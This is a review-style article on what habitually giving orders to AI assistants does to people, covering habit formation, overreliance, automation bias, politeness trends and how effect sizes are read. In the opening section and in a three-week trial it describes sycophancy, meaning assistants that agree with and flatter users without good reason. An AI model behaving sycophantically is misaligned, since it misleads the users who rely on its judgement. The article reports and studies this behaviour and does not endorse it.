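# How habitually giving orders to AI systems affects people: dependence, deference and character

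## What could change in people who give orders to AI, and how it is measured

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks on a person's instruction. Many people direct them several times a day, mostly through short written requests, and researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy have begun to ask whether this habit changes the user. The proposed changes include accepting wrong advice, losing skills, treating other people worse and becoming less honest. Because these changes concern the user, they do not depend on whether a machine can mind being ordered about.

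On a fairly typical day, an office worker might ask an AI assistant to shorten an email, explain a clause in a lease, repair a spreadsheet formula and suggest a dinner from what is in the fridge. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, information seeking 24.4% and writing 23.9%. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system. Some people delegate to an agent, an AI assistant that carries out many steps on its own after one instruction.

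A colleague asked for the same help might be busy, might say no, and might form an opinion of someone who asks the same thing three times. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, describe exchanges with conversational AI, by contrast, as "instant, compliant, and largely consequence-free". Assistants answer within seconds, and Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, note that current systems hardly ever decline except for safety reasons. Users don't have to be polite and owe nothing afterwards. Gu and colleagues report that people write to AI more directly than they do to other people, with more commands and less polite framing. Many assistants are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with and flatter the user without good reason, so they may not object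 to a poor idea.

People also often ask AI for the entire output in one go. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude and found that users did this in 41% of them, which was the lowest score for breaking a task into steps.

### How a habit forms

*Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) describes a habit as a learned link between a situation and a response. The link strengthens a little each time a person pursuing a goal responds to the situation in the same way and gets a reward. Eventually the situation alone brings the response to mind, and the person acts on it without deciding to. With an AI assistant, the situation might be a blank page or an error message, the response typing a request, and the reward a usable answer seconds later.

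The usual test for a habit is to make the reward worthless and see whether the behaviour continues. Wood and Rünger describe an experiment in which researchers gave cinema-goers stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when they disliked it. In a campus meeting room, without the cinema as a cue, people with the same strong habit ate little. By this standard, someone who consults an assistant forty times a day because it helps each time may have no habit. Better evidence of a habit would be that someone keeps asking for help with something they know the assistant does badly, or asks it to do a sum they could do faster in their head.

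Directing AI may not become habitual in this strict sense. Wood and Rünger report that planning and deliberate choice hinder habit formation, and that habits do not always form in complex tasks where different responses bring different rewards. Someone who thinks about each task before delegating it is therefore somewhat less likely to form the habit. But opening the assistant could become automatic even if the request that follows takes thought.

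Habits also take time to form. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of health behaviours such as flossing and exercise. Two of them gave median times of 59 and 66 days, with individuals ranging from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the widest range, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. These figures are rough, because the studies measured habit strength by questionnaire and 11 of the 20 had a high risk of bias. A behaviour that people repeat twenty times a day might also become habitual sooner than daily flossing. *App-Based Habit Building Reduces Motivational Impairments During Studying* describes earlier research in which automaticity rises steeply over the first repetitions and then levels off, so a new user's early weeks could matter most.

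A one-session experiment cannot by itself show that a habit has formed. It can show that behaviour changed straight after using AI, but irritation at losing the tool, or a temporary shift in how much effort feels reasonable, could produce the same result. Researchers would need to test people again later, once the original reason for the behaviour has gone. A study reported in Communications of the ACM came close to this. Lauren Treiman and Chien-Ju Ho of Washington University found that people changed their behaviour to teach an AI system what is fair, and kept to the new behaviour later, with no AI present. Teaching a system differs from giving it orders, though, so the result shows only that contact with AI can have a lasting effect on behaviour.

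### The separate claims

The literature contains at least eight claims about what directing AI does to people.

| Proposed effect | What would change | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | The person lets the AI system's judgement settle a matter that they could judge | A manager adopts the assistant's ranking of job applicants without forming a view |
| Reduced autonomy | The person's choices come less from their own aims and reasons | Someone takes a job on an assistant's advice and cannot explain the choice |
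| Reduced persistence | The person stops working on difficult tasks sooner | A student skips more problems |
| Deskilling | The person loses an ability through lack of practice | A programmer makes more errors unaided than a year earlier |
| Dependence | The person is less able or less willing to manage without the AI system than before | An employee puts off a letter until the service is back online |
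| Carryover | A habit or attitude formed with AI systems shows up in dealings with people | A user becomes curt with colleagues |
| Dishonesty | The person cheats more when an AI system does the act | A seller has an agent write a misleading advert that they would not write themselves |
| Worse character | Lasting traits such as patience or respect deteriorate | Impatience appears in many settings, for years |

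Gu and colleagues call carryover "norm leakage", and others call it "spillover". The last claim draws on an old philosophical argument that how people treat things that cannot be wronged still shapes their character.

Any of these effects could occur without the others. A doctor might lose skill at reading scans unaided but still check every suggestion from the software. A student might give up sooner on fractions but remain as polite as ever. Some of the effects could also reinforce each other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that people who lose skills may also become worse at judging when to trust an AI system. Such a link needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence for each effect.

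### Reliance, overreliance, deference and dependence

Reliance is acting on what an AI system says or produces. A driver who follows a map app to an unfamiliar address relies on it, and usually gains by doing so. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it, as when the driver passes a "road closed" sign because the app shows a route. Underreliance is rejecting output that is right when one's own view is wrong, as when a driver ignores a correct traffic warning and sits in the jam. A taxi driver who knows the town but takes the app's route without considering another defers to it, even if the route turns out to be the best one. A person who can no longer find the way without the app depends on it, however good its directions are.

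Researchers define overreliance in much the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that in decision-making research, overreliance means accepting output that is wrong or harmful. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, which rules out rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is an action, while trust is an attitude. For example, someone in a hurry can accept an answer they only half trust. One common explanation for overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking and judgement.

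Ibrahim and colleagues also separate overreliance, a failure on one occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement and learning. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases that an AI system had generated. The lawyers overrelied on the system, but one cannot tell from this episode whether they could still do legal research. Using an aid does not always amount to dependence. A shopping list is an example of cognitive offloading, which means using an external aid for mental work one would otherwise do oneself, but most people who write lists could still remember an item such as milk without one.

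The meaning of "dependence" is much less settled. The same heavy user could count as dependent in one study and not in another, which affects how to read the numbers. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, use the word for routine use of a helpful tool, which may be harmless, and reserve "addiction" for compulsive use despite bad consequences. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) saw chronic use, efficiency and delegation as contributing to dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations, does not count long sessions, use across many areas of life or a preference for AI as dependence if the user still functions independently.

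### What each kind of evidence can show

Short randomised experiments give the clearest evidence on cause and effect. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people for three of them, each lasting about 10 to 15 minutes. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, while a second group worked unaided. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups attempted three more problems alone. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference on the last three problems suggests that the assistance caused it. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make them larger or smaller.

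Trials lasting weeks can begin to show how using AI changes people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 people who either discussed personal matters with an assigned AI system every other day for three weeks or belonged to a group without one. Repeated measurement let the researchers distinguish effects that grew over time from those present early on. Users' sense that the AI understood them rose over the three weeks, while their mood after each conversation stayed flat or slipped slightly. However, the main comparisons were between a sycophantic AI and a neutral one, so they concern the system's style more than AI use itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, a project scheduled for January to December 2026, centres on a randomised trial, lasting several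 months, of how AI use affects the way people see and treat others. The project description says that little is known on the subject.

Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it, since experiments that introduce people to AI show only how it affects newcomers, who are getting harder to find. Zhao and colleagues had 625 regular ChatGPT users abstain from AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension that blocked 36 services. However, everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out some of the people most attached to it. Participants also knew how long they were abstaining, which may have affected their answers. A fifth dropped out before the final survey, more of them from the one-day group. Finally, the effects of giving up a familiar tool for two weeks may not be the reverse of the effects of adopting it over two years.

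Logs of real conversations record what people type when no experimenter has set them a task. Shao and colleagues studied 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026, using an AI model to label each one for attributes such as how much control the user kept. They tested the labelling instructions on samples of ten conversations per attribute and refined them until agreement with human labels on those samples rose from 56% to 100%, which is a small check for a dataset this large. The researchers received only grouped results and could not see what users did with an answer after closing the window. Logs of this kind describe how people give orders but contain no comparison with life without AI.

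Surveys can record experiences that logs miss, but they usually cannot separate cause from effect. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) reports on a questionnaire that 386 people completed. Compared with people who used AI less than daily, those who used it several times a day scored about 1.8 points higher on dependency for practical tasks, while those who used it once a day did not differ. Frequent use may create dependency, or people who feel dependent may use AI more. Surveying the same people again helps somewhat. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their own dependence three times over more than a year, and the average rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. Even the later average is near the bottom of the scale, and without a comparison group the rise could reflect better tools or new demands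 at work. Some surveys aim to describe a problem rather than measure how common it is. De Souza Santos and colleagues, for example, questioned 119 software practitioners to learn what forms reliance takes in their work.

None of these studies follows randomly assigned people for years, so claims about what a decade of giving orders does to someone are extrapolated from minutes or weeks of observation.

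### How to read an effect size

Experiments in this field often report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Gu and colleagues describe experiments by Tey and co-authors in which a total of 1,261 participants talked with the same AI model. Some believed it was an AI, and others believed it was a human called Alex. Those who believed it was an AI afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). If one picks a random member of each group, the person who believed they were talking to an AI will be the harsher judge about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The 57% is the share of a bell curve that lies below 0.17 standard deviations above the mean,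 where 0.17 is 0.24 divided by the square root of 2.

East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note on this conversion, gives the example of young American adults' heights, where a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time, a d of about 2. Jacob Cohen, who devised d, proposed the labels "small", "medium" and "large" to make it easier to grasp (Kim and colleagues, 2022). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Most effects in research on AI users are near the small end. A small average shift could still matter across very many people, but effects don't simply add up across sessions, so a d of 0.24 after one session does not become 2.4 after ten.

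The conversion works only for scores that roughly follow a bell curve. For a measure such as the number of skipped problems, where many people score zero, the raw averages are more informative. Researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes zero, the experiment has not ruled out the possibility of no effect. Studies that follow the same people over time sometimes use a variant, d<sub>z</sub>, which divides the average change by the spread of the individual changes. The rise in self-rated dependence in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* has a d<sub>z</sub> of 0.39, but this doesn't show a bigger effect than Tey's 0.24, because the two figures are calculated differently.

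## How people give orders to AI systems

People mostly address AI assistants in terse commands. Shao and colleagues sorted the Claude conversations in their study by the user's tone, and labeled 81.5% blunt and fewer than 1% rude.

| Tone | What the label covers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
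| Neutral | Matter-of-fact wording without the usual markers of politeness | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile language | 0.9% |
| Deferential | Excessive politeness or apology that plays down the user's own authority | 0.4% |

The labelling model had little basis for separating blunt conversations from neutral ones, since neither kind includes a "please" or a "thank you". "Summarise this article" could plausibly be either. Combining the two categories is safer, and gives about 93% of conversations without conventional politeness and 6% with it. Each conversation also received only one label, so a single "thanks" in twelve messages may not have counted.

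### What makes an order polite

Linguists call commands, requests and advice "directives", because a speaker uses them to try to get the listener to do something. According to the politeness theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1987, directives intrude on the listener and so threaten their "face", the self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. Speakers therefore soften them. Someone who wants a flatmate to turn the music down might add "please", ask "Could you turn it down?" or remark that it is loud.

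*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) points out that a chatbot has no "face", or public self-image, to protect, so a request to it can succeed without softening. On this view, a blunt user slights nobody, just as a person who types "weather Paris" into a search engine slights nobody. Whether people then become blunt with each other is a separate question.

### How much control users keep

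A person can give curt orders and still supervise the work closely. Shao and colleagues rated each conversation on a five-level scale of human agency, from the AI working alone to complete human involvement. They placed 72% of conversations on the fourth level, where the human leads and the AI assists, and 18.2% on the two lowest levels, where the AI does most or all of the work.

How often users left most of the work to the AI varied widely by task. They did so in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation slides and 53.3% of those about converting documents between formats. They did so in 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance and 4.2% of those about fixing household electronics and other consumer hardware.

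The 72% figure probably overstates users' role somewhat. The instructions to the labelling model defined "human leads" as the AI needing human input to complete the task. In a chat window, nothing happens until the user types the next message, so many conversations could meet that definition even if the user contributed very little thought.

Shao and colleagues ranked tasks by how much harm an error could do and how hard it would be to undo. Users took the output without changes in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks, but in only 13% of those about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5 for the most trivial. So although many users ask for the whole product at once, most of them then go back and forth over it.

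Reworking the output was the most common response at every level of stakes. It peaked at 60% on the second-highest level and fell to 52% on the highest, where more users asked for explanations without requesting changes. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens oversight where it matters most. But asking what a clause means before signing a contract is also a form of checking, and it may be the only one a non-lawyer can do.

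These figures could be wrong in either direction. Some people edit a text after the conversation ends, which would make unmodified use rarer than it looks. But "reworking" included asking Claude to revise its own draft, so a user could count as reworking a letter without writing any of it.

The study has two larger limits. The researchers tested their labelling method on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, not on the Claude conversations they studied. The sample also came entirely from the Claude chat website, so it left out Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Shao and colleagues note that such products account for a large and growing share of AI use at work. Someone who runs agents all day probably leaves more to the AI than the people in this sample did.

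### Changes between 2023 and 2025

Users seem to have become less polite as chatbots became familiar. Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share publicly. Nearly all were directives. The share of directives with a politeness marker, such as "please", "hello" or "could you", fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 2 to 8 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

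A larger change was the rise, from 37.1% to 52.0%, in the share of task requests that didn't state the action the user wanted. For example, a user might paste in an essay and expect comments, or type "to English" instead of "translate this to English". Part of the rise came from follow-up messages such as "continue", which were more common in the 2025 sample. Among opening prompts alone, the share rose from 32.4% to 44.6%.

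Imperatives such as "translate the song" fell from 34.1% of directives to 28.0%, and requests phrased as questions, such as "Can you translate this song?", fell from 83 prompts to 51. Sentence fragments and pasted material with no instruction rose from 80 prompts to 164. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have learned how much the system can infer. If they are right, the typical order has become shorter and vaguer but not harsher.

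None of this shows that any individual changed. ChatGPT's audience grew enormously between the two samples, and people who shared conversations in 2023 may have been more talkative and curious than those who did in 2025. People may also tend to share conversations that are unusually successful or funny. Šekrst and Karlić corrected the labels by hand after AI models made a first pass, but they did not calculate how often independent annotators would agree.

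Prompts in a preliminary sample from a Reddit community where enthusiasts discuss prompting techniques showed signs of the opposite trend. Technical users have reasons to write longer and more explicit instructions, because detail helps with demanding tasks. A programmer who writes a page of specifications is practising something quite different from a student who pastes in a question with no instruction, though both are giving orders.

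### Politeness within a session

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) presents evidence that the same people change their tone as they use an AI. In the experiment, 1,684 participants each completed a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI. Their politeness declined as they went on, rose briefly at the start of a second task, and then declined again.

That brief recovery makes it less likely that people's manners had changed for good. People may just be polite when they start a new task and drop the formalities once it is under way, as they do with colleagues. Lazebnik and colleagues did find that politeness wore off faster with AI than in conversations between people. However, the human conversations came from an existing dataset, so the tasks and the people may also have differed.

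The researchers also randomly varied whether the AI was represented by a human face, a robot icon or no picture. Participants stayed polite for longer when the picture was more human-like, and longest with the face. This suggests that people respond partly to a sense of being with someone, even when they know they are typing to a machine.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used AI every day were less polite to it in the raw data, but slightly more polite after adjusting for other differences between participants. Younger participants were less polite overall, which may explain some of the gap in the raw data. The adjusted result is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that daily practice makes people curter with AI. The experiment is also fairly old, having run between May and July 2024, and it used a single model.

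Individual styles vary widely around averages like these. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, examined 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant played by a hidden human. Sixteen participants wrote in a style the researchers called hyper-efficient, often typing only "next". Seven were polite and engaged, and six asked many questions with some courtesy. The remaining participant thanked the assistant, praised it and apologised for asking about a quantity again.

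### Swearing and insults

Few conversations with chatbots contain outright abuse, but many users have been abusive at some point. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November on an analysis which found that about a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Searchable, an analytics company, did the analysis using its own data, and it is not an academic study. According to the Ukrainian news report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (24 Канал, 2026), it covered 8 million voluntarily shared messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from September 2025 to September 2026. On average, 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

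People who volunteer their chat logs may differ from those who don't, perhaps by being less embarrassed about what the logs contain. The one-third figure also depends on how many of each person's chats the company could see, since a longer record is more likely to include at least one bad day.

A third of users could have been rude at least once even though Shao and colleagues labelled only 0.9% of Claude conversations rude. If rude conversations were spread randomly among users, a third of users would have had at least one after about 44 conversations each, which is less than one conversation a week over a year. Some people are much ruder than others, so it would take more conversations to reach a third.

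*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it had refused or lectured the user. These figures suggest ordinary frustration with a tool that doesn't work, more than the anger at refusal that might be expected from people used to instant compliance. But refusals are also much rarer than mistakes, so the figures are weak evidence of which provokes people more.

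### Whether tone changes the answer

If rude prompts produced better answers, users would have a reason to practise rudeness. Two researchers at Penn State University, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar, reported such an effect in 2025 after putting 50 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in tones from very polite to very rude. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* that prompts like "Hey, gofer, figure this out" got 84.8% right, four percentage points more than the very polite ones, which is a difference of two questions out of 50.

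Their follow-up in July 2026 used 570 questions, seven tones and four models. Tone changed answer length by up to 44.3% but affected accuracy much less. Rude and threatening prompts got shorter answers, while polite and flattering ones got longer ones, which cost more to produce.

Mehta and colleagues collected 22,500 answers from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and found that polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, while impolite ones lowered it. English prompts worked best when they were courteous or direct, Hindi prompts when they were deferential, and Spanish prompts when they were assertive. Of the five models, Llama was the most sensitive to tone.

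These results conflict less than they seem to because the researchers measured different things. Dobariya and Kumar counted correct answers, while Mehta and colleagues scored eight qualities, including clarity, depth and readability, but not factual accuracy. A polite prompt could therefore get a fuller and more pleasant answer that is no more likely to be right.

The findings on length are harder to reconcile. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 conversations, with one AI model playing the user and another the assistant. Impolite users received wordy answers, with up to 48% less information per unit of energy than polite users got. This reverses the Penn State pattern, though explaining a recipe leaves far more room for padding than picking an option in a multiple-choice test. In the same simulations, users who asked engaged questions received up to 38% more information than hyper-efficient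 users, who type things like "next", but their answers were up to 90% longer and so took more time to read.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments and may respond differently. Dobariya and Kumar thought that more advanced models might ignore tone. The comparison between insults and elaborate courtesy has little bearing on the typical user, who is neither insulting nor courteous, and none of these experiments gives that user a strong reason to change tone.

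In Searchable's data, users got a problem fixed after 31% of complaints with swearing and 41% of calm ones, according to 24 Канал. (葉 gives 24% and 35%.) But harder problems are both less likely to be fixed and more likely to make people swear, so the swearing may have done no harm. What the user says about the error may matter more. Shao and colleagues found that 76.8% of the conversations in which users corrected a factual error ended productively, as did 81.5% of those in which they challenged the model's reasoning, and a user can do either bluntly.

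Saving effort is the more likely incentive for terseness. If "to English" gets the same translation as "Could you please translate this into English?", the user has no practical reason to type the longer request. Users also face public pressure to be terse. Šekrst and Karlić quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "please" and "thank you" cost the company tens of millions a year, although he called it money well spent. Saved effort is probably not the whole explanation, since it should make the most practiced users the tersest. The daily users in Lazebnik and colleagues' experiment were slightly more polite than others after adjustment, and the enthusiasts on Reddit spelled out more of what they wanted.

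## Why people follow wrong advice from machines

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant whether a client can deduct the cost of a home office. The assistant gives a clear answer, with reasons, within seconds. The bookkeeper would otherwise have looked up the rule or admitted to being unsure, but now more searching seems less worthwhile. The bookkeeper misses the exception that makes the answer wrong, feels surer than before and passes the advice on.

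Most accounts of automation bias describe some version of a sequence in which a person receives advice, searches less for other evidence, becomes more confident and adopts the advice. They differ on why the person searches less. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two explanations. One is that people use the machine's output to save the effort of checking. The other is that they trust the machine more than its record warrants. Someone who is only saving effort should change their mind when they notice contrary evidence, but someone who trusts the machine too much may still follow its advice.

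### Errors of omission and commission

Early research on automation bias in aircraft cockpits produced the standard distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a writer leaves "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. An error of commission is acting on a wrong instruction from the machine when other available evidence contradicts it, as when a writer accepts the spellchecker's change to a client's surname despite having the correct spelling in the client's email.

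*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when certain events occurred, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

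Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Only one of them obeyed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% obeyed all six.

On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Saving effort therefore seems a better explanation than overtrust, at least in this experiment. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map also made more errors, but they reported this feeling after the task, when some may have been looking for an excuse.

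The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Those with the aid got about 11 more events right when it was correct, but about six fewer when it was silent or wrong.

Aviation Today also describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

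Users of AI assistants seldom have a fully reliable source to check answers against, so anyone who suspects an error has to find evidence first. Most of the errors users make are probably errors of commission, because they ask for an answer and then act on it. They can also make errors of omission, such as signing a contract because an assistant they asked to look for problems mentioned none.

### Measuring reliance

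Counting how often people follow wrong advice exaggerates overreliance, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. A better measure compares each person's answer with the one they would have given without help.

Suppose someone judges whether each of 100 invoices is fraudulent and then sees an AI system's verdict on it. The AI is right on 80. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, the person is right on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20.

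| Number of cases | AI | Person alone | Person right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right | Right | 60 |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The person's accuracy rises from 70 to 79. However, the person gave up six of the ten correct answers that the AI contradicted, and kept five of the 20 mistakes that it could have put right:

overreliance = 6 / 10 = 60%

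underreliance = 5 / 20 = 25%

The other 70 cases do not count towards either rate, because the person and the AI agreed.

None of these figures is much use alone. Someone who always obeyed the AI would have 100% overreliance but score 80, one more than the person in the example. Someone who ignored it would have no overreliance but score 70. Someone who always knew when to follow it would score 90. How much harm overreliance does also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were right on 99 invoices out of 100, even complete overreliance could cause at most one error.

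To calculate these rates directly, researchers must record each person's own answer before showing the advice. But asking for that answer may make people think harder than they normally would. Many experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who have AI with people who don't, but this shows only the net change for the group.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI answers with little scrutiny. They looked for it in three experiments with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

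In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles, and two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time.

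People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those figures include puzzles on which they never opened it. They rated their overall confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

Another experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, while the others rejected 20%. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, either could have produced the improvement. In the remaining experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not clearly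 change how well they told good advice from bad.

The word "surrender" implies that people stopped thinking. These experiments cannot establish that, because they recorded people's answers but not how they reached them. Many people reach the same wrong answer unaided, and it came with a reason, so someone could have considered the reason and found it convincing. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed wrong advice less often in the first experiment, and people who trusted AI more followed it more often. Both patterns could occur whether people stopped thinking or were convinced by the reason.

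### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response to a hard question is to decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. The three researchers, who work in France and Italy, ran five experiments with 3,132 people and asked six questions about visual details in films:

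- the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix"
- Agatha's signature hairstyle in "The Grand Budapest Hotel"
- the colour of the team's uniform in "Bend It Like Beckham"
- the vehicle that Monica drives in "Like a Cat on a Highway"
- the colour of the turtle in the animated film "Momo"
- Asenath's pet in "Joseph: King of Dreams"

People rarely write about such details online, so the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer.

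In an experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across all groups that were scored for accuracy and had no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The drop in "I don't know" answers explains little of that difference, because even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, the remaining answers in the group without AI would have averaged only about 36.

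Small payments made people a little more likely to say "I don't know." In three experiments, some participants won 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time, up from 2% with no money at stake. People without AI declined 41% of the time, up from 32%. On these averages, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries do above search results, and people said "I don't know" just as rarely.

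Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. This does not quite follow, since the participants had no way of knowing that. A person with a good AI assistant at home has reason to expect it to give the right colour for a football shirt. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but were often right on the others. No one has tested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with an AI that is usually correct, or whether that would be a loss.

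The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. If people had consulted the AI only when they had no idea, they would have given about as many correct answers as the group without it, plus many wrong ones. They gave about a third as many correct answers, so some must have abandoned an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly. They asked for advice on about five of the six questions, so many probably consulted the AI before finding out whether they needed it.

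### Doctors and teachers

People can follow wrong advice even in their own field, though experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

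| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were not treating patients, and a real product that was wrong on 30% of scans would soon become known as unreliable. The experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from a good system. Most users are in that position when a generally good system fails.

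Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 trained doctors to two groups. Both groups could choose to consult a language model's recommendations on six written cases. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other's had deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

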